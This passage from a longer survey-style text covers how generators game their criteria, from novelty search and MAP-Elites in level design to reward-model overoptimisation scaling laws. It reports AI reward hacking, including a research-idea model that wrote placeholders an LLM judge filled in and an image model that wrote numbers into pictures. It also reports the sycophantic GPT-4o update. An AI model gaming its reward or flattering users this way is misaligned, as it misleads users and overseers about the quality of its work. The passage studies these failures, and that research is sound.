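The explanation is convincing for this search, but the comparison with people makes Picbreeder look better than it should, because its users could stop at any picture they liked, while each run had to hit one particular picture out of an enormous number. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but they answer that Picbreeder's real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures. Other methods also do better at reaching the targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*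 (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports later findings that searching for diversity helps, and that gradient descent, which adjusts all the connection strengths of a fixed network together to reduce the error, works well. Picbreeder also had a criterion, its users' taste, although nobody had to write it down.

### Novelty search

Automating Picbreeder requires something to replace that taste, and novelty search replaces it with difference. The designer chooses features that describe a candidate, and a distance d between two candidates' features. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

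novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ d(x, xᵢ)

The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Suppose the only feature is the length of a maze's shortest route, k is 2, and the archive holds mazes with routes of 10, 12 and 14 moves. A new maze with a 13-move route is one move away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. Maze B, the 22-move corridor from the beginning, is 8 and 10 moves away from its nearest neighbours and scores 9. A second 22-move corridor scores (0 + 8) / 2 = 4, and a third scores 0. Copies score lower, but the first corridor still scores highly, as it would under a reward for long routes.

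Woolley and Stanley cite experiments in which novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often and faster than a search that rewarded progress toward the exit. In a deceptive maze, a dead end leads close to the exit, so a search that rewards closeness keeps returning to that dead end. Success in these experiments was easy to judge because the search either reached the exit or didn't. A designer who wants a thousand good levels has no such test and needs some other way to select for quality.

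### Keeping the best level of each kind

Quality diversity methods search for many good solutions of different kinds in a single run. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known one, MAP-Elites. The designer divides the possible levels into cells according to their features, and each cell keeps only the best level found for it. The program fills some cells with random levels, then repeatedly picks a stored level, mutates it and works out which cell the result belongs in. It stores the new level if that cell is empty or holds a worse one.

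Take small dungeons, with three ranges for the number of enemies (0–4, 5–9 and 10–14) and two for the length of the route (under 20 moves, and 20 or more). That makes six cells. Let quality be 1 − 2 × |w − 0.5|, where w is a simulated player's win rate, so that a dungeon it wins half the time scores 1. These are five invented steps:

| Dungeon | Enemies | Route | Win rate | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
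| 1, random | 3 | 15 | 90% | 0.2 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2, random | 4 | 12 | 70% | 0.6 | Replaces dungeon 1 |
| 3, random | 12 | 30 | 5% | 0.1 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4, mutated from 3 | 8 | 30 | 40% | 0.8 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5, mutated from 4 | 11 | 28 | 20% | 0.4 | Replaces dungeon 3 |

The designer ends up with dungeons 2, 4 and 5. A search for quality alone would have returned at most dungeon 4, and might have missed it because its parent, dungeon 3, was the worst of the five. MAP-Elites kept dungeon 3 because nothing else in its cell was better, which is how the procedure applies the argument about the eye's ancestors.

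The designer still has to choose the features, the boundaries between cells and the quality score. If the features had been wall colour and the number of torches, the program could have filled all six cells with recoloured copies of one dungeon. The boundaries put dungeons with four and five enemies in different cells but treat five and nine as the same kind. (One variant of MAP-Elites moves the boundaries during the run to follow the levels it finds.) Researchers have made these choices in very different ways, as a selection from Gravina and colleagues' survey illustrates:

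| Content | Features that vary | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Decks for the card game *Hearthstone* | Spread of card costs | Difference in health |
| Attack patterns for shooting games | What happens in a playthrough | Valid and playable |
| Mario scenes | Which game mechanics the player triggers | Playable and simple |
| Dungeons | Linearity, symmetry, similarity, patterns | Playable, with certain room properties and patterns |

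Linearity and symmetry do less harm as descriptions of a level than as measures of quality, because describing a level as straight doesn't assume that it is better than a winding one. Features still have to describe something players notice. They can also depend on each other. In the Mario scenes, some cells stay empty because a player can't kill an enemy without jumping.

A search can game the quality score separately in every cell. If the simulated player in the dungeon example had a blind spot, the search could exploit it six times instead of once. But the designer would see the six results side by side and might notice what they had in common. Gravina and colleagues similarly suggest that quality diversity can expose biases in a fitness function. They also note that it performs an expressive range analysis during the search, since the filled cells map what the generator can make.

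### Variety among playable levels only

Constrained novelty search uses novelty without a graded quality score. It keeps Sorenson and Pasquier's two populations, one of playable levels and one of broken levels, but selects the playable levels for novelty instead of fun. One variant also selects the broken levels for novelty. In both versions, a broken level stays out of the playable population however novel it is. Researchers have used this method to generate map sketches, measuring the distance between two maps as the share of tiles that differ.

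*Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* (Beukman, Cleghorn and James, 2022) shows why the restriction matters. It compares level generators on the diversity measure described earlier, the difference between the moves a planner makes in two levels. In Mario, grids of random tiles were the most diverse levels, with a score of 0.72, but only 8% of them could be finished.

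A constraint does not exclude levels with faults that the test misses. Rewarding novelty may even favor these levels, because a broken level that passes the test is likely to look unlike the others.

### A generator that needed two kinds of novelty

Beukman and colleagues evolved generators instead of levels. Each generator is a small neural network that starts from a random grid and goes through it tile by tile. For each position, it takes the surrounding tiles and four random numbers as input and outputs the tile to place there. Once evolved, it makes a maze in about 2 milliseconds, while the other methods they tested took seconds, except for random tile placement.

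Ordinary novelty search compares the members of a population, which here are generators. To measure the distance between generators Gᵢ and Gⱼ, the program has each make N levels and compares them in pairs:

D(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) = (1/N) × Σ d(Lᵢₙ, Lⱼₙ)

A generator can get a high score this way even if it always makes the same level. Suppose one generator always makes the same maze, and another always makes a second maze that differs from the first in half its tiles. The distance between them is 0.5, which is high, but each generator gives a designer only one maze. Beukman and colleagues therefore added a second term, the average novelty of a generator's levels relative to each other. In the maze game, each novelty term made up about 40% of the fitness score and solvability the other 20%, while in Mario solvability made up half.

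They compared the result with a genetic algorithm that searches for levels directly, with and without a novelty reward, and with two PCGRL agents. Each figure averages five runs of 100 levels:

| Method | Solvable mazes | Route diversity, mazes | Solvable Mario levels | Route diversity, Mario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator, two novelty terms | 100% | 0.13 | 98% | 0.38 |
| Direct search | 100% | 0.41 | 99% | 0.33 |
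| Direct search with novelty | 92% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.20 |
| PCGRL, wide | 100% | 0.43 | 74% | 0.55 |
| PCGRL, turtle | 95% | 0.43 | 70% | 0.55 |

In the mazes, the generator rewarded for variety had the least varied routes of the five, though its results differed a lot between runs. Adding novelty to the direct search did not increase diversity either. Beukman and colleagues suspect a mismatch between what novelty rewards and what the diversity measures record. Another likely reason is that each of the 100 levels came from its own search. Novelty rewarded a level for differing from the other candidates in that search, which the program then discarded, and not for differing from the other 99 levels. The settings of the two direct searches also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. The PCGRL agents trained for at most an eighth of their intended time on Mario, which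 may explain their low solvability there.

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from an appendix that compares 11 distance functions for the mazes. With four of them, including the plain distance between two grids of tiles, the planner solved all of a generator's mazes with the same moves, so route diversity was zero. Yet the mazes produced using the plain tile distance were among the most varied when measured by compression distance.

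A generator can make every maze solvable and keep most of the available novelty by reusing one path. The player goes from one corner of a 14-by-14 grid to the opposite one, and the shortest possible route covers 27 tiles. The generator can carve the same 27 tiles into every maze and fill the other 169 at random. If half of those are walls, two of its mazes differ in about 43% of their tiles, compared with 50% for two completely random grids, a loss of only about a seventh.

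A distance based on routes did no better, with a route diversity of 0.001. This can't be gaming, because under that distance a generator that repeats one route earns nothing for variety among its own levels. The search probably failed to find a generator with varied routes. It could easily satisfy the distance based on tiles, but that was the wrong goal. Comparing routes was closer to the right one but too hard for this search.

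### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Kate Compton, who named this problem, compared such output to bowls of oatmeal. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) retells her point that it is easy to pour 10,000 bowls in which every oat lies in a different place, but hard to make anyone care about the differences. The usual example is *No Man's Sky*, a space game with 18 quintillion possible planets. Gravina and colleagues attribute much of the backlash against the game to a lack of variety that players could perceive.

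A large number of possible outputs is easy to achieve. Once the generator exists, a 64-bit number is enough to identify any one of eighteen quintillion (about 2⁶⁴) planets. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to prove that the size of a generator's range is related to the complexity of its most complex output. A simple counting argument illustrates the result. Fewer than 2⁶⁴ programs are shorter than 64 bits, so among 2⁶⁴ different planets at least one needs a program of 64 bits or more. But 64 bits is very little, and the number of planets doesn't guarantee any more complexity than that.

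Two measures of difference can give opposite results for the same pair of levels. If one level is a checkerboard of walls and floor, and the other is the same checkerboard with walls and floor swapped, every tile differs, so the share of differing tiles is 100%. But both levels have the same number of walls, so the difference in tile counts is zero. Most people would call the two levels nearly identical.

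Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024), in *Not All the Same*, point out that developers tend to choose a similarity measure by convention or personal preference, without knowing whether players would agree. They showed 456 people levels from *Candy Crush Saga* and *The Legend of Zelda* in groups of three, and asked which of two levels was more like the third. People find it easier to be consistent when making such choices than when giving scores on a scale. The answers are public, so a designer can check a distance function against them before running a search that maximises it. However, the participants judged pictures, and two levels that look alike may play very differently.

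*Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* suggests a different remedy, tying variation to what the player does. In the game *The Mary Jane of Tomorrow*, the player trains a robot, and the generated dialogue reflects the training. A robot that has read about cowgirls speaks with an accent, and one that has studied botany becomes very particular about apples. By the essay's standard, each variation must mean something in the game, but it needn't open up a new strategy. A distance measure that ignores tiles the player can't reach is a small step toward this standard, but there is no general formula for deciding whether a variation means something.

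### Asking a language model what is interesting

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that any hand-made measure of novelty or interest is subject to Goodhart's law and leads to output that scores well without being truly novel or interesting, such as endless trivial variations. Their criticism carries some weight because two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, invented novelty search. They propose asking a language model what is interesting instead, since it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people mention what interests or bores them.

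OMNI chooses training tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent. It starts from learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, measured as the difference between a fast and a slow running average. A task whose averages are 0.40 and 0.25 has a learning progress of 0.15, while one the agent always or never solves has none. (The actual formula also gives extra weight to tasks with low success rates.) Learning progress would also exclude the T-maze from the previous section, on which both regret and learnability failed, because guessing keeps the success rate at one half.

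Measuring learning progress doesn't separate trivial variations from interesting tasks. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can still make progress at collecting two, three and four. So the program tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which others people would find interesting. The program then multiplies the chance of picking a task the model judges boring by 0.001.

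Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, and in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. In a third test, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote the code that checks whether the agent has done them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

| Test | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
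|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 "interesting" tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two tests and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them, presumably because collecting nine pieces of wood takes little more skill than collecting one.

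These are large gains, but the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. The 90 boring tasks in Crafter were the interesting ones with bigger numbers, such as "collect 7 wood". Another 1,023 were dummy tasks that the agent always failed. OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own list, so GPT-3, the model in that test, could evidently recognize repeats. It also handled boring tasks that were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. Recognizing repeats is useful, because tile-based distances fail at it, but it is much easier than judging which of two new tasks is worth learning. OMNI's lead in the kitchen comes partly from having easier tasks, because the other two methods drew random sequences of conditions, which were mostly too hard.

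None of these tests trained a task generator to score well with the judge. In Crafter and BabyAI the model filtered a fixed list, and in the kitchen GPT-4 was not trained to invent high-scoring tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that such training might eventually make the judge's ratings worthless, and they suggest correcting the judge with human feedback as often as necessary. OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has the environments themselves written in code, which gives a generator far more room to produce something odd.

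### Picbreeder without people

The 2026 study by Earle and colleagues comes closer to a test under pressure. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that accepts images. In each session, the model picks a published picture or starts afresh, selects parents for 20 generations, then publishes one result with a title. A fresh copy of the model, with no record of the earlier sessions, rates published pictures from 1 to 5, and highly rated ones are more likely to be offered for further breeding. Thousands of rounds of selection therefore push the pictures towards whatever the model tends to select and rate highly.

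Three measures describe the resulting collections. One is how closely some picture matches each of 1,824 nouns. Another is how widely the pictures spread out in a space where similar images lie close together. For the last, a language model writes a caption for every picture, and the program measures how widely the captions spread out in meaning. Higher is better for all three, and each figure for the model averages six runs of 2,000 sessions:

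| Who selects | Match to nouns | Spread of pictures | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, remembering ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

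With default settings, the model published dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone, and its captions were hardly more varied than those of random pictures. Giving it a longer memory made the repetition worse. In several runs with a ten-step memory, it kept returning to soda cans seen from above. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, shows the top-rated pictures from one such run, all of them can lids with the maximum rating of 5.00. Each may have been a good picture of a can, as the judge's ratings implied, but those ratings did not prevent the repetition.

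The most varied collection came from giving the model 1,000 different personalities, such as a user who is "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay". Its captions were slightly more spread out than those of the human collection, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. But 10% to 20% of its pictures were dense, unreadable patterns, usually grey, that rarely appeared under other settings. The search had not rewarded the spread of captions, so the score was misleading even before anyone optimised it.

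Earle and colleagues think these patterns work like adversarial images, which exploit quirks in how a model processes images. The website compares them to pictures that earlier researchers evolved to fool image classifiers, and says that textures can satisfy the model's preferences "as readily as" objects. This explanation is plausible but not established. The patterns may each appeal to one odd personality, or they may be compromises that many personalities can read something into. The researchers suggest captioning the same picture repeatedly, which would help distinguish the two because a compromise should get a different description each time. They also call for other people to judge the collections, which only the researchers did in this study.

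A better model may not solve the problem. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and developed even deeper fixations. People also made bigger jumps than the model did. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

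## Experiments with judges learned from human data

The language model that replaced Picbreeder's users had learned human preferences indirectly, from text and pictures that people had made for other purposes. A more direct way to automate human judgement is to record people's choices, train a model to predict them, and have the generator maximise the prediction. A search can query this learned judge thousands of times, far more often than a panel of players would tolerate. But the judge is trained only on the kind of content that people rated, and a search can produce content well outside that range.

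### Neural critics in the 1990s

In 1991 Karl Sims presented a program that evolved pictures under a user's constant guidance, much as Picbreeder did later. Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried to replace the user with a neural network. They recorded a person's choices, trained networks of five different designs to predict them, and let the networks guide the evolution. They wanted only pleasing images similar to those from the interactive sessions, which should have kept the search close to the data, but they still report shortcomings as well as successes.

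In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, Spector and Alpern evolved programs that answer one jazz melody with another. Their first critic scored the answers by hand-written rules from a jazz textbook, such as the balance between familiar and new notes. They then replaced these rules with a three-layer neural network, which, according to Spector, they had trained on a small set of Charlie Parker melodies. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that high-scoring music did not appeal artistically to the author under either critic. One listener's opinion is weak evidence, but the first search needed only 21 generations of 250 programs to find music that scored well without appealing to that listener. Spector and Alpern later combined the rules with the network, and listed "communities of critics" among the ideas to try next.

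### Pictures that only a classifier recognises

Image classifiers are learned judges too, because they are trained on photographs that people labelled. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the 1,000 categories a classifier could assign. A picture's quality was the classifier's confidence that it belonged in the category. In one version, the search evolved small drawing networks like Picbreeder's, and after 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88%. Yet people could seldom tell what the pictures were supposed to show. For example, the classifier labelled a pattern of yellow and black bands a school bus. When the search altered pixels directly, the results looked like television static, and a simpler classifier for handwritten digits labelled such static as digits with more than 99.99% confidence.

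A classifier is trained only to tell its categories apart, so if yellow and black bands are enough to distinguish buses from everything else in the collection, it need not learn to require wheels or windows. Nguyen and colleagues added the evolved pictures as a category of their own, retrained the classifier and searched again. The photograph classifier's median confidence in the new images fell to 12%, but however often they repeated the process with the digit classifier, the search found new images that fooled it.

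In *Innovation Engines* (2015), the same researchers used almost the same search, again evolving drawing networks and rewarding the classifier's confidence, but this time they wanted a varied collection of interesting pictures. They entered a selection in a juried student exhibition that accepted 35.5% of submissions. The jury accepted the pictures and gave them an award.

The two set-ups differ mainly in the intended quality. The yellow bands game the criterion if the goal is a recognisable bus, but they may be exactly right if the goal is striking abstract pictures, because a thousand categories push the search towards a thousand different patterns and the drawing networks favour regular shapes over static. The jury's verdict applies only to the pictures that the researchers picked out, so the result still depended partly on human taste.

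### A second judge in place of people

None of these experiments measured how quality changes as a search optimizes harder against a learned judge. Measuring this directly would require new human ratings at every stage. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI described a cheaper method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Their generator was a language model that answers written requests. Normally, people compare pairs of answers, and a judge (here called a reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer. The researchers instead treated the scores of a judge with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" judge to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimised the generator against one of the smaller judges, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold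 judge, whose scores did not affect the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the generator write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original generator's. For best-of-n it is

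KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so picking from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and picking from 60,000 gives 10. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it then bends downwards. Suppose that for best-of-n α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented figures). The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero when d is 5, or about 200 billion answers. The researchers settled on the best-of-n curve after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

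Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because it started better, but it exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did.

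Reinforcement learning looked much slower than best-of-n at both raising and lowering the gold score when measured by divergence. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a generator can change in many ways that affect neither score.

Independent, normally distributed errors, as in the earlier best-of-a-thousand calculation, can explain why the gold score lagged behind the proxy's, but not why it fell. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the generator produces answers unlike any that the proxy learned from.

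A common precaution is to penalise the generator for diverging from its original behaviour. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also calculate what a designer might gain by collecting new labels during training. If reinforcement learning covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new judge for each, the formula predicts an additional gold score of

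β × d × log k

With β at 0.2 and d at 5, using four judges in turn instead of one would add about 1.4. This calculation, which the paper did not test, assumes that every new judge has the same α and β and that the distances can be added together. Using more judges also would not help with ordinary noise, which affects α.

The experiment's design prevents it from detecting when the generator exploits a blind spot shared by the gold judge and the proxy, because the gold score need not fall. The curves measure only the mismatch between the two judges, not any mismatch between the gold judge and people.

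### What later experiments found

The generators in that experiment belonged to the GPT-3 series, so the values of its constants are now mainly of historical interest. The same rise and fall has also appeared under other methods, including some that train the generator directly on pairs of answers, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the decline for these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth. The formula for reinforcement learning, which contains a logarithm, fits these results well, but the best-of-n formula, a parabola in d, fits them about equally well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

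The 2022 experiment did not find a clean rule for how much more optimisation a larger set of comparisons allows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple argument. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and in their model it reveals nothing about any others. So the most it can do is help the generator find the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the quality of the best answer grows very slowly with their number, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm. A limit of K on the divergence restricts the gain in much the same way, so the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

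√(the smaller of log M and K)

When K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule suggests increasing K at the same rate as log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so with ten times as many comparisons, it makes sense to choose from about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy do not establish the exact formula, though the square root fit the results for the larger proxies better. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise changed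 about a third of the labels.

These are the best scores reached at any tested n, and the researchers identified that n by looking at the gold score, which a designer doesn't have. The rule is therefore more useful for estimating how valuable a set of ratings can be than for deciding when to stop a particular search.

### Image generators

Over-optimised pictures often show what went wrong. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin Black, Michael Janner and colleagues asked an image generator for a certain number of animals. The generator was rewarded when the judge, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave the right number. It learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the judge accepted this in place of the right number of animals. The researchers knew of no general way to prevent such failures. They looked through the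 saved versions of each generator and took the pictures they show from the last one before its output noticeably deteriorated.

That is early stopping with a person as the independent check. They chose it partly because the 2022 experiment had found that a divergence penalty worked no better. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Jie Liu, Gongye Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a newer kind of image generator. They trained it on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. Without the penalty, its pictures converged on one style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. With a suitable penalty, it reached about the same score and kept its variety, although training took longer. Stopping early would have meant a lower score. The two results do not strictly conflict, since the generators and judges differ, and the 2022 researchers had warned that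 their result might not hold under other settings.

Part of the trouble may lie in how the training uses the scores. *Flow-GRPO* takes its name from group relative policy optimisation, a method that makes a group of pictures from one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the standard deviation. Here are two invented groups of four:

| Judge's scores | After subtracting and dividing |
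|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

When the pictures in a group are practically equal in quality, the differences in the judge's scores may be pure error, but the generator receives the same push as it does when the scores show a large difference in quality. Yibin Wang, Zhimin Li and colleagues, in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for over-optimisation. They instead have the judge compare the pictures in pairs, and reward each picture by the share of comparisons it wins. This should make the training less sensitive to tiny differences in score, but it can't correct a consistent preference in the judge that people don't share.

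### Stories and research ideas

In *LitBench* (2025), Daniel Fein, Sebastian Russo and colleagues tested how well judges predict readers' preferences in creative writing, using 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known reader preferences. The best general-purpose language model they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges trained on about 44,000 other pairs agreed on 78%. In a further study, the trained judges' rankings of new stories written by language models also agreed with human readers' preferences.

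Those judges are useful for ranking ordinary stories. But none of the stories came from a generator trained to maximize their scores, so the 78% doesn't show how well they would work as a reward. If their errors share a cause, such as a tendency to overrate ornate prose, a generator could learn to exploit it in every story.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that did find such a weakness. The generator was a language model with 14 billion parameters, trained to propose research ideas. It received a question taken from a published paper and had to suggest a method for answering it. A larger language model judged the proposal using the question and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposal matched the paper's main idea and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues used published papers as the standard because comparing two ideas is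 easier for a language model than deciding whether one is original.

The average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by the eleventh. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and instead wrote a placeholder such as "... your answer here ...". While reasoning about the reply, the judge filled the gap with its own idea. This idea matched the paper because the judge had access to the abstract, so the judge awarded the point.

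The generator relied on the judge's ability to do the task itself, not on a surface feature that the judge overvalued, like length or ornate prose. A judge that outputs only a number could not have completed the placeholder, so the exploit is specific to judges that write out their reasoning. A more capable judge might be better at filling such gaps. The reward curve on its own would have looked like a breakthrough. Salimi and colleagues found the problem by reading outputs that had earned the full reward, and then changed the judge.

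They went through more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions and several designs. To compare them, they had seven experts label 177 generated ideas, some of which came from runs where the generator had gamed its reward. Four of the designs performed as follows:

| Judge | Accepted ideas that really match | Matching ideas that it accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical similarity of the texts | 58% | 69% | 76% |
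| One model, one decision | 85% | 49% | 82% |
| Simulated peer review | 90% | 42% | 80% |
| Two analysts who debate, and an evaluator | 100% | 30% | 78% |

They chose the last design, a small community of critics of the kind Spector and Alpern had hoped for. It is less accurate overall than a single model and rejects most of the good ideas. This makes sense for a reward, because rejecting a good idea only deprives the generator of one chance to learn, while accepting an empty one teaches it to write more of them.

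The paper overstates this judge's reliability by calling it a "foolproof gatekeeper". The percentages imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas really matched and that the final judge accepted about 17 of them. With no mistakes in 17, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%, and repeating the test five times on the same ideas adds little evidence. The researchers also used these 177 ideas to choose between the designs, so selection may explain part of the perfect score. A generator in training can also write ideas unlike any of the 177, which this test doesn't cover.

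The better evidence is a test in which experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. The trained model's ideas scored higher than the original model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and likely effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model had an advantage, because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Still, people rated the optimised output, which happened in few of the experiments with learned judges.

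### A borrowed reward for crystals

Generators do not always exploit a learned judge. One of the clearest examples comes from materials science, where the judge predicts energies instead of human preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a program that invents crystal structures. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing materials made of the same elements has a lower energy. The judge estimates the crystal's energy, and the reward depends on how that estimate compares with the energies of known competitors.

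They began with rewards of their own, and the generator exploited one after another:

| Reward | What the generator made | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The structure should hardly move when the simulation lets it settle | Structures that stay put but have implausible energies | Reward low energy |
| Strong bonding between the atoms | Fluorine compounds, which rose from 14% to 91% of the output | Compare with competing materials |
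| Energy as far below the competitors as possible | Lithium–oxygen compounds with few known competitors | No extra reward for beating the competitors |
| The same with that limit, plus a score for geometry | Other oxygen and fluorine compounds with few known competitors | No score at all if there are fewer than 12 competitors |
| The same, plus scores for novelty and variety | Familiar single elements in new arrangements | Lowest score for single elements |

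In the fourth case they also penalised the generator for diverging from its original version, but the share of fluorine compounds still rose from 12% to 60%. Withholding the score where the comparison was unreliable stopped the drift but created the last exploit. Unscored structures could not count against the generator, so it moved towards producing them. More than half of the structures that a standard benchmark then accepted as stable, unique and new contained only one element, such as magnesium with its atoms packed differently.

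With all the changes in place, 45.5% of the output passed the benchmark, up from 13.4%, and single elements made up 0.4% of the passing structures. The researchers checked structures from several stages of the work with density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that was not used in the reward. Where enough competitors were known, its stability results matched the judge's in 63 of 67 cases.

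Prakash and colleagues then trained their generator on a reward taken unchanged from another crystal generator, Chemeleon2, and checked whether it was gaming that one. They compared each part of the reward before and after training:

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and uniqueness | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Variety of compositions | 0.473 | 0.648 |
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.125 |
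| Variety of structures | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Total | 1.551 | 1.811 |

The total rose by 17%, and the share of valid structures that were stable or nearly so rose from 27% to 32%. The energy score improved along with the property it represents, and the researchers conclude that the generator optimised the reward "without an exploit, but weakly". Novelty was at its maximum from the start, so the generator could learn nothing from it. Two thirds of the gain came from more varied compositions, which are easier to produce than stable ones.

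Chemeleon2's reward rescales every part to the same range, which leaves energy with only about 30% of the signal that the generator can learn from. This weak signal probably explains part of the good behaviour, and a generator that optimised harder for energy might have found the same gaps as before. The result also comes from a single training run. The audit does show how to tell whether a reward is working, by finding which part of the score has risen and checking whether the property it stands for has risen too.

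Even here, too many of the structures that passed the benchmark were single elements (7.5%, compared with 1.0% for Chemeleon2 itself). The borrowed reward doesn't account for the number of elements, which didn't matter with Chemeleon2 because it rarely produces single elements. A reward that is safe with one generator can therefore miss faults in the output of another.

### Thumbs up

The best-documented failure in a released text model involved ratings from its users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other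 changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a reasonable signal to use, since a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with an answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had changed several things at once and had no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its account of the cause is an informed judgement. Its account of the checks before release is more certain. The automatic evaluations looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks that decided the release measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval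 that the model had learned to win.

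## Case reports of generators exploiting their criteria

OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update is a case report written by the people who ran the system. People share most such stories by word of mouth, but two collections, which have two organisers in common, have recorded some of them.

### How the stories were gathered

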